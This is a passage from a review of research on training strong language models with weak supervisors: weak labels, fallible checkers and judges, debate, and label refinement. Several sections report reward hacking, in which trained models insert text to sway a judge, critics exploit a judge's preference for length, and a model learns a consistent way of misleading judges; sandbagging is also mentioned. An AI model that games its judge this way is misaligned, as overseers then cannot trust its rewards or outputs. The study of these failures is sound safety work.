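| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

Training on the judge's verdicts made the Llama model worse. It improved the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by 4.4 points, compared with 15.9 for training on the program's verdicts. Letting the judge overturn rejections did more harm than good for three of the four models, but using it to estimate how often the program was wrong helped all four. A judge that is too unreliable to decide individual cases can therefore still be good enough to estimate another checker's error rate.

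### Weak models that rank replies

Chatbot prompts usually have no single right answer, so the checker's verdict is often a preference between two replies. In Tao and Li's experiments, student models trained on a small model's rankings did about as well as those trained on human rankings, as scored by a separate reward model, although the small model agreed with the human preferences on only 60.6% of pairs.

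One explanation is that the human preferences are unreliable. When the ranker and the human disagreed, the reward model agreed with the ranker 44.3% of the time. In an example from Tao and Li, someone asks which vegetables offer the most health benefits. The human preferred a reply that asked for clarification, while the ranker preferred one that recommended kale and broccoli. The disagreements also tended to involve replies of similar quality. When GPT-4 compared each pair of replies ten times, it was less consistent on these pairs than on those where the ranker and the human agreed.

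However, the student may have gained more from imitating good replies than from the ranker's choices between them. Tao and Li also trained a student only on pairs where the ranker had disagreed with the human. Its score rose by 1.79 points, compared with 2.61 for a student trained on all the pairs. In the disputed pairs, both the chosen and the rejected replies scored above 5 on average, while the student had started at about 2.2. Since the student first learns to imitate the chosen replies, it would have improved substantially whichever reply the ranker picked.

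Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, used a measure that avoids some of this problem. They counted how often the trained student's reply scored higher than the reply of the same student after imitation alone, so a figure above 50% suggests that the ranking added something. They also gave more weight to pairs on which the ranker was confident:

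weight = 2 × (ranker's probability for its preferred reply − 0.5)

A pair where the ranker is 95% sure gets a weight of 0.9, and one where it is 55% sure gets 0.1. Across three datasets and three training methods, students with 13 and 14 billion parameters averaged 69.1% with the weighted rankings, 65.7% with unweighted weak rankings and 65.8% with human ones. This fits Tao and Li's finding that the ranker makes mistakes mainly on close pairs, where they matter less.

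The comparison with human preferences needs some caution. Afzali and colleagues ran each experiment once and scored the results with reward models. Each student's imitation stage also used replies chosen by its own supervisor, so the percentages probably don't share a common baseline. In their test on one dialogue dataset, a ranker trained with Tao and Li's method agreed with the human preferences only 52.1% of the time. Yet a 13-billion-parameter student trained on that kind of ranker's choices scored almost the same as one trained on human choices (56.7% versus 56.9%). If a ranker barely better than chance can match human supervision, the scores may not be very sensitive to the quality of the supervision.

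These results look far better than those of Burns and colleagues, whose students recovered only about 10% of the gap on preferences, but the studies used different measures. Burns and colleagues measured how well the student predicted human choices, while Tao and Li measured the quality of the replies it wrote. Tao and Li, like Afzali and colleagues, used stored replies, so neither study's ranker had to judge the student's own replies.

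### Why more attempts stop helping

If a checker accepts some wrong answers, generating more candidates improves the result only up to a point. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a system that makes N attempts at a problem, submits one of the accepted answers at random, and fails if the checker accepts none:

chance of submitting a right answer = (share of accepted answers that are right) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

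Here s is the chance that the checker accepts any one attempt. The second factor, the chance that it accepts at least one, approaches 1 as N grows, which leaves the accepted-answer formula. For a problem with p = 0.6, TPR = 0.8 and FPR = 0.4, s is 0.64.

| Attempts | At least one attempt is right | System submits a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 48% |
| 2 | 84% | 65% |
| 4 | 97% | 74% |
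| No limit | 100% | 75% |

With a single attempt, the system does worse than the model alone because the checker rejects some right answers and there is nothing to replace them. More attempts soon make up for these rejections, but they can't fix false positives, because each one gives the checker another chance to accept a wrong answer.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling in programming. They used the original tests of two coding benchmarks as the checker and much larger sets of tests to decide whether a program was really correct. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A model's program wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

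For weaker models, a larger share of the programs that passed were wrong. Some of these models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o however many attempts they made, because GPT-4o's programs were right more often than the programs of theirs that passed. This is consistent with the finding that strong models' mistakes are harder to catch, because a weak model makes more mistakes, so more of them get through even if the checker catches a larger share. Iyengar found on similar coding benchmarks that the checker's FPR rose with the ability of the model writing the programs.

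When wrong answers are penalized, the best number of attempts is often small. Stroebl and colleagues gave each system one point for a correct program and subtracted four for a wrong one that passed the check. All four Llama and Code Llama models in that comparison scored best with five or fewer attempts. The models solved the easy problems within a few attempts, so later attempts went mostly to hard problems, where a program that passed was more likely to be wrong. When the penalty was high enough, the best number of attempts was zero.

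The same thing can happen when developers collect training data by sampling answers until the checker accepts one. They will eventually get an accepted answer to almost every problem, including those the strong model can't solve, for which every accepted answer is wrong. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that this limits how much reasoning models can gain from such data, but they didn't train any models to test this.

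### Asking the checker again

Repeated checks, like repeated labels, average out random mistakes but not consistent ones. If a judge always accepts the same 40% of wrong answers, a majority vote over many of its checks will still accept them.

Voting can even lower the share of accepted answers that are right. Suppose 60% of wrong answers each fool the judge two times out of three, and the rest never fool it. A single check accepts 40% of wrong answers, but a majority vote over many checks accepts the whole 60%. If every right answer has an 80% chance of acceptance per check, voting also raises the TPR from 0.8 to nearly 1. With p = 0.6, the share of accepted answers that are right still falls from 75% to 71%. Iyengar proves that this share falls whenever voting increases the FPR by a larger factor than the TPR. Language-model judges met that condition on MATH-500, a set of competition maths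 problems, but not on graduate-level science questions.

Using different judges may not solve the problem either. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges.

It therefore makes sense to measure a checker before relying on it. Iyengar's method starts with a small set of problems with known answers and uses the results to choose how many attempts to make, which models to use and how often to check. On new problems, its choices came within 0.8 percentage points of the best available option, while each fixed rule it was compared with, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. Lu and colleagues similarly measured TPR and FPR for pairs drawn from 37 models, then used the accepted-answer formula to predict how much each checker would improve each solver's results. The predictions matched the gains measured by resampling,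 so a developer can compare possible checkers without resampling with each one.

### Combining several weak checkers

Several checkers with different weaknesses can do better than any one of them. Suppose three checkers each have a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.4 and make their mistakes independently. If p = 0.6, then 79% of the answers that a majority accepts are right, compared with 92% of the answers that all three accept. However, requiring all three to accept rejects more right answers, keeping only 51% of them.

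Some checkers are more accurate than others, so their verdicts should get more weight. Weaver, the system in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, estimates each checker's accuracy mainly from how often the checkers agree. In a simplified example with no answer key, checker A agrees with B on 66% of answers and with C on 58%, while B and C agree on 54%. If their mistakes are independent, each is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, and all are better than chance, the only accuracies that fit are 90% for A, 70% for B and 60% for C. A gets most of the weight because B and C each agree with A more often than with each other.

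Weaver used Llama 3.3 70B to write answers and a collection of judges and reward models of up to 70 billion parameters to check them. It averaged 87.7% on reasoning and maths tasks, compared with 86.7% for OpenAI's o3-mini, which had much more training in reasoning. The checkers were weak in the sense that they were unreliable, but some were as large as the model they were checking. Weaver improved the results by choosing among the model's answers, without training the model further.

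The estimates depend on the checkers making different mistakes. If B and C tended to miss the same errors, they would agree more often without being more accurate, and the method would overestimate their accuracy. Checking their verdicts against correct answers to a sample of the problems would reveal the overestimate, but the agreement rates alone might not.

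## What goes wrong when training on each signal goes on too long?

Training on a weak supervisor's signal can help a strong model at first and harm it later. If the model trains on weak labels for too long, it starts to reproduce the labeller's mistakes. If it trains on a checker's verdicts instead, it may learn to write wrong answers that the checker accepts, which researchers call reward hacking.

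A labeller's mistakes are fixed before training starts, but a checker's error rates change as the model changes. Training too long against a checker can also do more damage, because a model that exploits its checker can end up getting almost every problem wrong, whereas a student that copied its labeller perfectly would be as accurate as the labeller.

### Learning the labeller's mistakes

In OpenAI's 2023 study of weak labels, the student's accuracy usually kept rising during training when the supervisor and student were close in ability. When the supervisor was much weaker, accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had been through the dataset once. Since the student hadn't seen any example twice, it was probably learning patterns in the supervisor's mistakes rather than memorising individual labels.

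Stopping training at the best moment would have raised the share of the gap recovered by about 5 percentage points on chatbot preferences and 15 on the language benchmarks. But finding that moment requires knowing the correct answers, and using the weak labels instead gave only about a third of the improvement on the language benchmarks.

How quickly the student learns the weak labels' mistakes depends on the kind of mistake. The OpenAI researchers made several sets of artificial labels with the same accuracy. The student soon learned the mistakes when the wrong labels were all on the longest questions, but it often kept improving throughout training when they were on random questions. In the most extreme test, the researchers wrote the weak label into the question itself, making it trivial to copy. The students then recovered almost none of the gap, compared with about 20% normally. That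 would be a problem if human mistakes are as easy for future models to copy.

Shi, Cheng and colleagues studied the problem in maths, where the labels are full solutions (*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, 2025). They had Llama 3 8B label school maths problems to train Llama 3 70B. The labeller scored 74.8% and its student 75.2%, while a student trained on correct labels scored 80.4%. They then had the labeller answer each question ten times and kept only the questions on which enough of its answers agreed. A student trained on these scored 80.3%, almost as high as with correct labels.

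Filtering too strictly made the results worse, because the questions a weak model answers consistently tend to be easy. With the strictest filter, average difficulty fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, and the share of questions on counting and probability fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. To recover some of the harder questions, Shi and colleagues had the improved student answer the discarded ones, and again kept only consistent answers. Training on both sets raised the score to 81.5%, compared with 78.8% when they added all the student's answers.

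Labels without any reasoning did more damage, because a wrong answer with no working teaches the student nothing useful. A student trained only on its labeller's final answers scored 13.6%, below the labeller's own 14.6%. With correct labels, it scored 30.9%.

These comparisons show that wrong labels limit a student's accuracy. They don't show how accuracy changed during training, so the harm may have been there from the start.

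### How reward can rise while the answers get no better

Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 problems right, and its checker accepts 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Later in training, the model still gets 600 right, but its wrong answers are more convincing, so the checker accepts 70% of them.

| | Early in training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 480 of 600 | 480 of 600 |
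| Wrong answers accepted | 160 of 400 | 280 of 400 |
| Average reward | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.41 | 0.11 |

A developer who saw only the reward would think training was going well. The problem shows up in the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well the checker's verdicts match the truth. The MCC is 1 for a checker that is always right, 0 for one that is no better than chance, and −1 for one that is always wrong. Its formula uses four counts: right answers accepted (TP), right answers rejected (FN), wrong answers accepted (FP) and wrong answers rejected (TN).

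MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

For the early stage, this is (480 × 240 − 160 × 120) / √(640 × 600 × 400 × 360), or 0.41.

The MCC always has the same sign as Youden's J, but it also depends on how often the model is right. If the model's accuracy rose from 60% to 90% and the checker's error rates stayed the same, the MCC would fall from 0.41 to 0.28. A falling MCC is therefore stronger evidence of a problem when accuracy isn't rising.

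### A fixed judge and a model that overtakes it

Reward and accuracy diverged with a real judge in Google DeepMind's August 2026 experiment, in which a fixed Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged a Flash-class model's maths. Kenton and colleagues used problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition. The problems had known answers, but the researchers used these only to measure accuracy and the judge's MCC, except in one comparison run.

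With the judge alone, the reward kept rising. Accuracy went up from just under 66% to 72.6% and then declined, while the judge's MCC fell steadily. Accuracy changed too little to explain much of the fall in MCC.

About 30% of the way through training, roughly 90% of the model's solutions contained text meant to influence the judge. By 60% of the way through, nearly all did. The judge's written assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, even though the judge had not changed.

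A model may learn to exploit a judge more easily than it learns mathematics. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, the judge-only reward rose faster on the training problems, but accuracy on new problems was worse. They suggest that a model can exploit a weakness in the judge on almost any problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a few questions where the judge is easy to fool could affect how the model answers all the others.

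The researchers also tried to make the judge's job easier by having the model write its solution in short numbered steps, but accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster. In every set-up they tried, a model trained directly on the judge's reward learned to exploit it. Kenton and colleagues suspect that a model trained strongly enough will find the flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless there is an added safeguard.

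Exploitation can appear even without training. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) had a model write up to 20 answers and selected the ones that did best with the judge. As the number of answers grew, the selected ones convinced the judge more often but were correct less often. Adding a critic removed this effect. The test used only 10 coding questions, so it is weak evidence about the effect's size.

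### What an opposing critic changes

In DeepMind's debate version, the model writes a solution as the solver. It then reads that solution as the critic and argues against it before the judge votes. The solver's reward is the share of the judge's votes that favour the solution, and the critic's reward is the rest. Training improves both roles at once, and the developer keeps only the solver afterwards.

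With the critic, the judge's MCC held up for much longer. Accuracy peaked about two points higher and then stayed near its peak. Kenton and colleagues consider this stability more important than the higher peak. Without correct answers, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked or when to stop training.

Slower training may explain part of the delay, because the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and only about half of each batch trained the solver. Kenton and colleagues also don't fully know which kinds of exploitation the critic prevents, so the reason it helps is unclear.

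The critic's reward influenced its behavior more than its instructions did. In one version, the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions and point out only errors that mattered. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but it rarely did so later because conceding brought no reward. Similarly, a solver told to give wrong answers obeyed at first, but training brought it back to about the same peak accuracy as a solver with normal instructions.

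A critic was more useful when the judge was weaker. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems itself. Training against this judge alone led to faster hacking. Adding a critic slowed the hacking, and letting the solver reply to the critic slowed it further, although the reply had not helped in early tests with the normal judge. With the reply, accuracy nearly matched that of ordinary debate with the normal judge. The weaker judge's MCC started lower than the normal judge's but fell at a similar rate, so the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level.

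### When the critic exploits the judge

A critic can also win by misleading the judge. In DeepMind's preliminary experiments, the critiques kept getting longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues report that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. They fixed this by penalising critiques over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words.

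The 150-word limit has a drawback, because some mistakes take longer to explain. Even with the limit, the critics mixed real objections with quibbles about the problem's wording and emphatic but empty claims. Kenton and colleagues think that players trained to debate will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in some way.

The judge is part of the problem. In a separate test, the researchers used the true answers to train a critic. It learned reasonably well when they rewarded it for classifying solutions as right or wrong, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth. The judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from or too hard to change.

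Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, ran a similar experiment at about the same time. Their solver and critic were Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the weaker judge was Llama 3.1 8B. The solver's accuracy rose throughout training and ended between the results of training on the judge alone and training on the true answers. But when the critic had a second turn, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 steps. The critic had learned to attack every solution harshly, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. The same thing happened more slowly with a stronger judge.

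The two experiments differ in ways that could explain why only one judge held up. DeepMind limited the length of the critiques and used harder problems, which left its model more to learn. Wells and colleagues plotted only one run of each type and put more work into the debate prompts than the judge-only ones. They also think their rules were at fault, because the critic always spoke last and had no incentive to be honest.

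The solver improved even though the judge got worse. A critic that attacks every solution mainly causes the judge to reject correct solutions. Training still pushes the solver toward right answers as long as they do better than wrong ones on average.

### Random and systematic errors

Wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances can have very different effects on training. The theory based on Youden's J assumes fixed error rates, so it misses the part of this difference that comes from the model learning to cause or avoid the checker's mistakes.

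In *Checking the Checkers*, an October survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) concluded that the structure of a checker's errors matters more than their rate. When errors are random, the checker is equally likely to reject any right answer, and equally likely to accept any wrong one. Systematic errors depend on a feature of the question or the answer, such as its format. A model can't learn to cause random errors, but it can learn to produce or avoid a feature that affects the verdict.

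Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) introduced the distinction in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With a perfect checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. They then added one kind of mistake at a time to the checker.

| Mistake added to the checker | Effect on the model |
|---|---|
| Random errors at moderate rates | Learned more slowly, but ended up about as accurate |
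| Rejecting right answers in one common format | Learned more slowly, but ended up about as accurate |
| Accepting wrong answers close to the right number | Improved, then stalled |
| Accepting any answer with a certain feature | Stalled or collapsed, depending on the feature |

A model can learn to avoid wrongful rejections. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every answer in English, which at first included nearly all the correct ones. One model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic as usual.

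Wrongful acceptances are more dangerous. A checker that accepted near misses was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50 of training. All attempts at a problem then earned the same reward, so learning stopped.

The last row of the table shows that the result depended heavily on the feature. A model ended up at 64.3% with one feature but fell to 0.6% with another, compared with 85.6% with a perfect checker. The first feature tended to appear in solutions with ordinary working, so the model kept doing the calculations. The second accompanied a style of solution in which the model made up its final answer, and the reward made that style more common.

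Egashira and colleagues measure this with what they call the conditional advantage of a feature. It is the average of

(true reward − average true reward for the problem) / standard deviation

over all the answers that have the feature. Suppose a model gets a problem right in 40% of its attempts, but in only 10% of those with the feature. The standard deviation is about 0.49, so the conditional advantage is (0.1 − 0.4)/0.49, or about −0.61.

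Common features with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while those with a positive one led to a plateau. Rare features with a negative value usually disappeared before doing any harm, but those with a positive value could spread along with the right answers until accuracy stalled.

It is therefore hard to predict the outcome from a checker's error rates before training. In one test, Egashira and colleagues made the checker accept near misses on only one side of the right number. It made fewer errors at first than the one that accepted near misses on both sides, but the models trained with it did worse, probably because they learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

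With a perfect checker on every tenth step, most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing a collapse took one on every second step. In most cases, the model kept the feature that fooled the imperfect checker but combined it with correct working.

The mistakes in these experiments were artificial, and real ones don't always lead to exploitation. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which incomplete tests of computer programs raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2 points, and the exploitation never grew. In another study, 5 of 10 otherwise identical maths runs with a language-model judge collapsed, so chance also seems to play a part. Most of this evidence comes from maths, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

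### Rubrics and stronger judges

For tasks without a single right answer, developers often give the judge a rubric (a list of criteria) and base the reward on how many the answer meets. Exploitation is harder to measure on these tasks because there is no answer key. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead uses a stronger judge from a different model family. Every 20 training steps, both judges grade the same answers, and a growing gap between their scores suggests that the model is exploiting the weaker judge.

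How quickly a model finds a weakness varies a lot. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built eight known biases into a rubric judge. According to Gupta and Joshi, models began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two.

A stronger judge doesn't help if the rubric leaves something out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions with a strong judge. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of prompts, but equally good judges without the rubric preferred the original on 78.4%. The trained model had become worse at answering the question even though it was better at meeting the listed criteria.

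A judge that reasons before giving a score seems harder to exploit, but the reasoning may only hide the exploitation. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as their standard of quality. They taught smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores, then used those models as judges to train others. When the judges gave scores without reasoning, every trained model eventually exploited its judge. Larger judges, with up to 14 billion parameters, only delayed this.

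The large model gave steadily higher scores to models trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters. But Liu and colleagues read the answers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with the smaller judge and found that it had learned a consistent way of misleading judges. The same approach also misled GPT-4.1 on a public creative-writing benchmark, where the Llama model scored 89.6%, just behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%.

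The small judge had learned from the large model's reasoning, so the two may have shared weaknesses. Judges trained without that reasoning were exploited in the usual way, and the large model's scores fell. A stronger judge is therefore an unreliable substitute for correct answers, especially if the weaker judge learned from it.

Tests on stored answers did not predict these problems. A 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the large model's scores slightly more than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (87.8 versus 85.9 out of 100), yet training with the two judges produced very different results.

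### Judges that age

Zhou and colleagues found that stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot. A judge that is good enough at the start of training may therefore become less accurate as the model improves, even if the model doesn't exploit it.

There is less evidence of this from training itself, where ageing is hard to separate from exploitation. Gupta and Joshi describe a weak judge of medical answers that increasingly gave the model credit for criteria it hadn't met. The share of such criteria among those newly credited grew from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend. In another study, a model was rewarded for matching its own most common answer, and the share of accurate rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising.

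DeepMind's debate experiment suggests that a judge's signal need not degrade quickly as the solver improves. The judge's MCC stayed stable long after the solver had overtaken the judge, though the judge had a critic's help and the solver improved only modestly.

Replacing an old judge with a newer model may deal with ageing, but Liu and colleagues' results suggest that it won't always stop the trained model from exploiting the judge. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a checker's error rates on the trained model's answers at the start and end of training.

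## Which job gets more out of the same supervisor?

In the closest thing to a direct comparison, a strong model improved when trained on a weak model's labels, but further training on the weak model's verdicts added little. The verdicts helped more when the researchers used them to correct the labels.

A fair test would use the same weak model, with the same training, for both labeling and checking, and would spend equal effort on each. It would then train identical copies of a strong model on the results. The closest studies all leave something unequal, so it matters what each one held fixed.

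### One small model in both jobs

*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) made a labeller and a checker from the same small language model. Both learned from the same half of a dataset with correct answers. The labeller learned to write solutions, and the checker learned to pick the correct solution over one from a half-trained version of the labeller. The tasks were school maths, database queries and following instructions safely. The supervisors had 2 or 7 billion parameters, and the students had 7 or 70 billion.

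Ye and colleagues first trained the strong model on the labeller's solutions. It did better than the labeller on every task but much worse than a copy trained on correct solutions. They then ran several rounds of direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the strong model wrote pairs of answers and the checker picked the better one. This improved the model little or not at all, and in some cases made it worse.

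DPO has a setting that controls how close the model stays to its starting point. The model learned the checker's mistakes when the setting was loose, and couldn't move far enough to unlearn the labeller's mistakes when it was tight. When the winners were chosen with an answer key instead, DPO improved the model, and the loose setting worked best.

The researchers got more from the checker with a method they call iterative label refinement:

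1. Split the labelled questions into two halves and train a copy of the strong model on each.
2. Have each copy answer the questions it didn't train on, since it may have memorised the mistakes in the others.
3. Have the checker compare each new answer with the existing label. If it prefers the new answer, replace the label, changing at most 15% of the labels per round.
4. Retrain the strong model from scratch on the revised labels.

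Suppose only the new answer is right for 20 questions, and only the old label is right for another 20. A checker that picks the right answer 70% of the time corrects 14 labels and spoils 6. Each wrong verdict leaves one label wrong, but the next model starts afresh. In contrast, each round of DPO continues training a model that earlier wrong verdicts have affected.

Refinement beat DPO in all four pairings of models and tasks. The checker's verdicts were necessary, because replacing labels without them made the student worse.

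The two uses of the checker were not quite equal, though. On maths and database queries, refinement used only pairs of answers that led to different results. In the first round, one answer in each pair came from the weak labeller, whose mistakes the checker had learned to recognise, whereas with DPO the strong model wrote both answers. Ye and colleagues never trained a strong model on verdicts alone, so they measured what verdicts add to labels, but not whether verdicts or labels work better alone.

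A repeat of the experiment used people. Online workers wrote answers to 1,000 instructions, spending one to two minutes on each answer and 30 to 60 seconds comparing each pair of answers. One worker, asked to explain a random forest (a machine-learning method), described an unmapped forest. Another worker later replaced this answer with the strong model's correct explanation.

Refinement again improved the student more than DPO did. The results looked most like the simulations with unreliable labels and reliable verdicts, which suggests that the workers were better at comparing answers than at writing them in a hurry.

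At the suggested pace, two rounds of 1,000 comparisons take about as long as writing 1,000 answers. The study doesn't test whether another 1,000 written answers would have helped the student more, which is what a developer with a fixed budget would want to know.

*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026) also supports using both signals in sequence. It reports that, for models trained to underperform, weak demonstrations followed by weak rewards worked more reliably than either alone.

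### Imitating a weak model or learning from how it changed

Imitating a weaker teacher can lower a strong model's performance to about the teacher's level. SIA-Lab, a joint lab of Tsinghua University's AI institute and ByteDance, used a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher that scored 51.3% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) after reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter student scored 56.7%, but its score fell to about 50% when it learned to match the teacher's probabilities.

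The student improved when it learned from the change that reinforcement learning had made to the small model. This is the method in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, and the signal for each piece of text is

log (small model's probability after reinforcement learning / its probability before).

Suppose the small model gave a useful step in a solution a probability of 10% before reinforcement learning and 20% afterwards, while the student already gives it 50%. Imitating the small model lowers the student's probability towards 20%, whereas the signal above raises it, because log(20%/10%) = log 2 is positive.

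The signal works like a checker's score. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model ideally produces

probability after ∝ probability before × exp(reward / β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. Rearranging this gives the reward as β times the signal, plus a constant for each question. The two versions of the small model therefore contain an estimate of the reward, even though neither solves problems as well as the student does.

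Both methods used the same trained teacher, but the better one also needed the version of that teacher from before reinforcement learning. The scores come from one pair of models on a 30-problem exam.

### Reliable supervision, but only of easy problems

A supervisor can also be weak because it can handle only easy problems. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* tests this with correct solutions to maths problems at levels 1 to 3 of a five-level benchmark. For levels 4 and 5, the strong model gets only the questions. This weakness differs from that of a labeller who answers every question but is often wrong.

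Sun and colleagues used the easy problems to train a solver to reproduce the solutions and an evaluator to score the steps of a solution. The evaluator could then score the solver's attempts at hard problems, for which nobody had supplied an answer.

The table shows results for solvers with 7 billion parameters. The two datasets contain different solutions. The evaluators learned from human labels for individual steps in PRM800K and from automatic step labels for MetaMath.

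| Training | PRM800K: easy | PRM800K: hard | MetaMath: easy | MetaMath: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy solutions only | 28.2% | 12.2% | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| Then reinforcement learning on easy problems with known answers | 42.0% | 14.1% | 50.8% | 15.3% |
| Then reinforcement learning on all problems, with the evaluator's scores added | 45.4% | 14.9% | 53.8% | 16.0% |

The last two rows are alternatives that both start from the solver in the first row. The evaluator seems to add little on hard problems. The test has about 260 of them, so the rise from 12.2% to 14.9% is seven more problems solved. Reinforcement learning with known answers to easy problems raises the number solved by five without the evaluator.

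The method of training on the scores mattered here too. When the researchers instead used DPO on all the MetaMath problems, accuracy on hard problems fell to 10.7%, lower than the solver's accuracy before reinforcement learning.

The evaluator was more useful for choosing among finished answers. In a similar experiment on programming, a 34-billion-parameter solver trained on introductory problems solved 3.3% of interview-level problems with one random attempt at each. This rose to 10.7% when an evaluator trained on the same introductory problems chose the best of 16 attempts. A solver trained on problems of every difficulty solved 5.0% with one attempt. The evaluator therefore made up for the missing hard examples, but the solver had to generate 16 answers per problem instead of one.

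Sun and colleagues conclude that evaluators generalize from easy to hard problems better than solvers do. Their results on choosing among answers support this, but in the maths experiments only the evaluator learned which individual steps were right or wrong, so the comparison isn't strictly between two uses of the same information.

### When a strong adviser helps a weak judge

A labeller can also ask the strong model for help, as in the 2024 judge experiments by Kenton and colleagues. They trained no models, so their results measure how good the supervision was, not what a student would learn from it.

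Debate helped mainly when the debaters could read an article that was hidden from the judge. A tool confirmed that their quotations were real, so the judge could rely on them. Debate did not help Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, even in this setting.

On questions without a hidden article, the debaters could offer only reasoning, and a weak judge may not be able to tell good reasoning from bad. GPT-3.5 did somewhat better after a debate than alone, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear difference, and Gemma 7B did worse. More rounds of debate didn't help. Asking judges to reason before deciding didn't help either, possibly because they then paid less attention to the debaters' better reasoning.

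A lone adviser was equally convincing when right and when wrong, which affects the two jobs differently. On the text questions without an article, the adviser chose the right answer 84% of the time. If the judge agrees with the adviser 90% of the time, whether the adviser is right or wrong, the judge is right 0.84 × 0.9 + 0.16 × 0.1 = 77% of the time. If the judge would have got 65% alone, the advice has made it a better labeller. But as a checker of that adviser, the judge has a true positive rate and a false positive rate of 90%, so Youden's J is zero and its verdicts give the adviser no information about which answers are right.

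When only one adviser argues for an answer, nobody points out the flaws in its argument. The adviser also probably makes its mistakes on harder questions, where the judge is less able to spot them. When a second copy of the strong model argued for the opposite answer, the judge got much better at rejecting wrong answers and slightly worse at accepting right ones. This fits DeepMind's later finding that an opposing critic kept a judge's verdicts informative for longer during training.

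### Labellers that read a debate first

Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a student on labels from a weak model that had read a debate. Two copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model argued over whether a proposed answer was correct. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to label answers with the debate in its input, and the larger model then trained on those labels.

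| | Science | Reading | Common sense | Chat preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model alone | 90.0% | 86.0% | 87.5% | 48.8% |
| Student of a labeller without debate | 91.5% | 88.0% | 88.2% | 49.5% |
| Student of one labeller that read a debate | 91.7% | 88.2% | 88.4% | 49.5% |
| Student of four labellers that read the same debate | 91.8% | 88.3% | 88.4% | 49.7% |
| Student of four labellers that each read a different debate | 92.6% | 88.7% | 88.8% | 50.2% |
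| Student trained on correct labels | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.8% | 50.8% |

One labeller that read a debate was barely better than one that didn't. Most of the gain came from averaging four labellers that had read different debates. The experiment didn't include four labellers without debates, but averaging alone probably doesn't explain the gain, since four labellers that shared a debate did little better than one.

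Measuring the share of the performance gap recovered makes the improvements look large. On science questions, that share rose from 44% to 76.5%, but accuracy rose by only 1.1 points because the whole gap was 3.4 points. On chat preferences, the share doubled from 35% to 70%, but even the student trained on correct labels did about as well as guessing.

Advice from a single copy of the strong model didn't help consistently. The student's accuracy was unchanged on science questions, slightly higher on common sense, and slightly lower on the other two tasks. This agrees with the 2024 judge experiments, although the adviser here argued for a randomly assigned answer, which was wrong half the time.

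These were all two-answer questions, so the experiment can't show whether a supervisor with this kind of help should label or check.

### Critics that only suggest revisions

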